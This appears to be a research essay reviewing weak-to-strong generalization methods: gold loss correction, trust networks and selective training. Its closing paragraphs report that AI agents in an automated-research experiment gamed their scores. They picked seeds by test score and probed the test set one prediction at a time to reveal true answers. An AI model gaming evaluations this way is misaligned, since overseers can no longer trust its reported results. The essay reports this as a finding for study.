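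Gold labels can also go into a prompt as worked examples. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven tasks and found that prompting with five gold-labeled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks for the largest models, but not for most smaller ones. Weak labels in the prompt gave worse results than gold labels. The models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining, which they suspect helps prompting more than fine-tuning. A task whose answers people don't know would be a harder test of prompting.

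### Correcting the loss for the supervisor's error rates

Gold loss correction, an older method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, uses gold labels to estimate P(W|Y), the supervisor's error rates for each true answer. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the weak labels.
2. Run this model on the gold inputs. For each true answer, average its predicted probabilities to get the chance of each weak label.
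3. Train a new student. On inputs with only a weak label, convert the student's probabilities for the true answer into probabilities for the weak label, and compare those with W.
4. On gold inputs, compare the student's probabilities with Y directly.

In the running example, step 3 turns a 90% chance of a true yes into a 74% chance of a weak yes. The student can therefore be confident about the truth without being equally confident about the weak label.

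The conversion uses the earlier formula for a student whose representation is independent of W given Y. The correction uses this formula from the start, whereas the penalty is meant to change the student until the formula is true.

Hendrycks and colleagues state a different assumption, that the weak label does not depend on the true answer once the input is known. This holds for any supervisor that sees only the input, and it justifies the estimate in step 2. But step 3 applies the same error rates to every input, which requires the stronger assumption that the supervisor's errors are independent of the input given the true answer. Among questions with the same true answer, the supervisor must be equally likely to err on every kind.

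Real supervisors break that assumption, so a capable student can still copy their errors. Suppose the supervisor always labels a certain kind of true yes as no, and the student can recognize that kind. If the student is certain of its answer, the corrected probability of a weak no is 80% when it predicts no and only 20% when it correctly predicts yes. Copying the mistake gives the lower loss, so the correction still rewards imitating errors that the student can predict. Training on the gold inputs in step 4 counteracts this somewhat.

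The penalty has an advantage here because it requires errors to be unrelated only to the student's output given the truth, not to the input. The two methods could also be combined. If the penalty succeeded, the correction's formula would hold for that student, so the correction could fix the student's cutoff and confidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the correction on labels from a weak image classifier. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, the weak labels were 40% accurate. The table shows the final network's error rate.

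| Gold labels | Gold labels only | All labels, no correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.9% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| 2,500 | 39.6% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| 5,000 | 31.3% | 25.9% | 19.2% |

With 500 gold labels, the correction lowered the error rate by only 1.4 points compared with ordinary training on all the labels. It helped more with 5,000, but training a network on the gold labels and blending its predictions with the weak labels worked slightly better.

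These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The networks were not pretrained, which is why 500 gold labels alone gave such poor results. The weak labels were also drawn at random from the classifier's softened probabilities, so many of the errors followed no pattern a student could learn. A pretrained student with a consistent supervisor would gain more from the gold labels, and the supervisor's mistakes would be more predictable and so easier to copy.

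### Gold labels that teach when to trust a label

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved toward learning which labels to trust. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust network estimates from a weak model's activations whether the model's answer is right. They used it to select the most trustworthy weak labels and trained students on those alone. The table shows accuracy for the largest student in each of two model families. Within each row, all three versions trained on the same number of examples.

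| Student and task | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, chess | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-13B, chess | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

On general knowledge, students trained on trusted weak labels did about as well as those trained on true labels, but on chess, OLMo2 fell far short. The trust network also worked on new data. After training on MMLU, it filtered general-knowledge labels on five other datasets. After training on one set of math problems, it filtered solutions to a harder set, and students gained about 90% as much from the filtered solutions as from true labels. The trust network became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

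This is the best recent evidence that a model can learn a general rule about when a supervisor is wrong from a limited set of true labels. But the main comparison omits the obvious alternative of training the student on the same gold labels that trained the trust network. The results in the true-label column come from a student trained on the correct answers to a different set of questions.

Avoiding wrong labels was also only part of the benefit. In the chess tests, most of the gain over random puzzles with true labels came from which puzzles the network selected. About 95% of the trusted labels were already right, and replacing all of them with the official answers slightly lowered the 14B student's accuracy, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Training on random puzzles with true labels gave 39.9%.

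Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, judge the student's reliability instead of the supervisor's. They use labeled questions from other datasets to train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. When it predicts with confidence that it can, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The table shows PGR with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student.

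| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Best of five modified losses | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Multi-task training | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Selective method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The multi-task row is the most relevant to the penalty, because it appears to use the extra labeled questions as an ordinary second task. If so, using gold labels to learn when to trust an answer beat training on them directly, but only by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. The extra questions also came from other tasks, and training directly on those helps less than training on gold labels for the task itself.

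A more basic problem with gold labels from elsewhere is that they may be biased too. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds, in a theoretical setting, that training on a mixture of weak labels and data from a related source generally does not lead to the true answer, because each part has its own bias. Gold labels from only the easiest questions could cause a similar problem for direct training, as they do for the penalty.

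### What a penalty could add

The best argument for the penalty is that learning when not to copy the supervisor may be easier than learning the task itself. Suppose a supervisor accepts wrong proofs when the writing is confident. A few hundred gold labels may be far too few to teach a student to judge proofs, but enough to show that confident writing misleads the supervisor. If the student can already judge proofs from its pretraining, it only has to stop relying on that cue. The success of the trust network on new datasets makes this more plausible. The penalty also uses the weak labels on the gold inputs, while ordinary fine-tuning on those inputs uses only the gold labels.

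However, training directly on the gold labels can teach much of the same rule. In a typical gold subset of 500, the correlated student from the running example makes 60 mistakes, 48 of them copied from the supervisor. Training on the true answers therefore mostly targets copied mistakes, without having to identify them. Contradictory labels were important in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which suggests that models learn from these corrections.

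The argument against the penalty is that it pushes the student away from the truth wherever the supervisor is right, which a gold label never does. The gold label also pushes harder against copied mistakes, where correction matters most. If the correlated student is 90% confident in a copied mistake, the gold label pushes it toward the truth with a force of 0.90 on the scale used earlier, compared with 0.12 for the penalty at λ = 0.8.

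Another advantage of two-stage training is that nothing rewards the student for matching its supervisor once it has moved on to the gold labels. With the penalty, the weak-label loss continues throughout training and rewards copying wherever there is no gold label, including on questions that people cannot check. Either student can still memorize 500 answers, and either can fail on those questions.

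Researchers could use the gold labels for both purposes, applying the penalty while the student trains on weak labels and then fine-tuning it on the same gold labels. To show that the penalty helped, this student would have to outperform one given only the second stage, with supervisor errors weighted as heavily as correct labels. The small extra gain for L2R suggests the difference would be modest, although L2R is a different method.

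### Methods that train without gold labels

A method that uses gold labels in training should also beat methods that train without them, which was a low standard in 2024. That year, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried a range of changes to weak-to-strong training, with Llama 3 8B as the student and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor. Ordinary weak-to-strong training worked on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but none of the changes consistently improved on it.

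In one experiment, the trained student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent benefit. Other experiments used simple classifiers on the strong model's activations to replace the weak labels or to remove the most suspicious 10%. These generally did worse than ordinary training. The confidence loss helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of these models' knowledge of such tasks. They also note that results varied so much between datasets that anyone using weak-to-strong training would need some reliable labels to check the outcome.

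A new method now has a much higher score to beat, at least on the chat preferences in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers. The Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97, while the best of four earlier methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand reached 0.23. Nine agents worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 20 percentage points, a new method could gain about 15 points over the human result but only 0.6 over the agents' result.

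Several of the agents' methods estimate which weak labels are reliable without using gold labels in training. One, with a PGR of 0.93, finds a direction in the strong model's activations that gives consistent answers when the two chat replies switch places, then gives more weight to weak labels that agree with that direction. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the patterns in the strong model's activations. This resembles the filtering that failed for EleutherAI, but the agents combined more signals, removed far more data and tuned their methods against test scores.

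Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the guesses it took from the untrained strong model were much less accurate. The EM posterior method showed no clear gain in production.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without improving weak-to-strong training. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the true answers to the test questions they were least sure about.

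The scores gave the agents indirect help from true labels. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as strict as about 10 over hundreds of hours. A comparison with an equal number of gold labels would therefore have to count the labels used to compute those scores.
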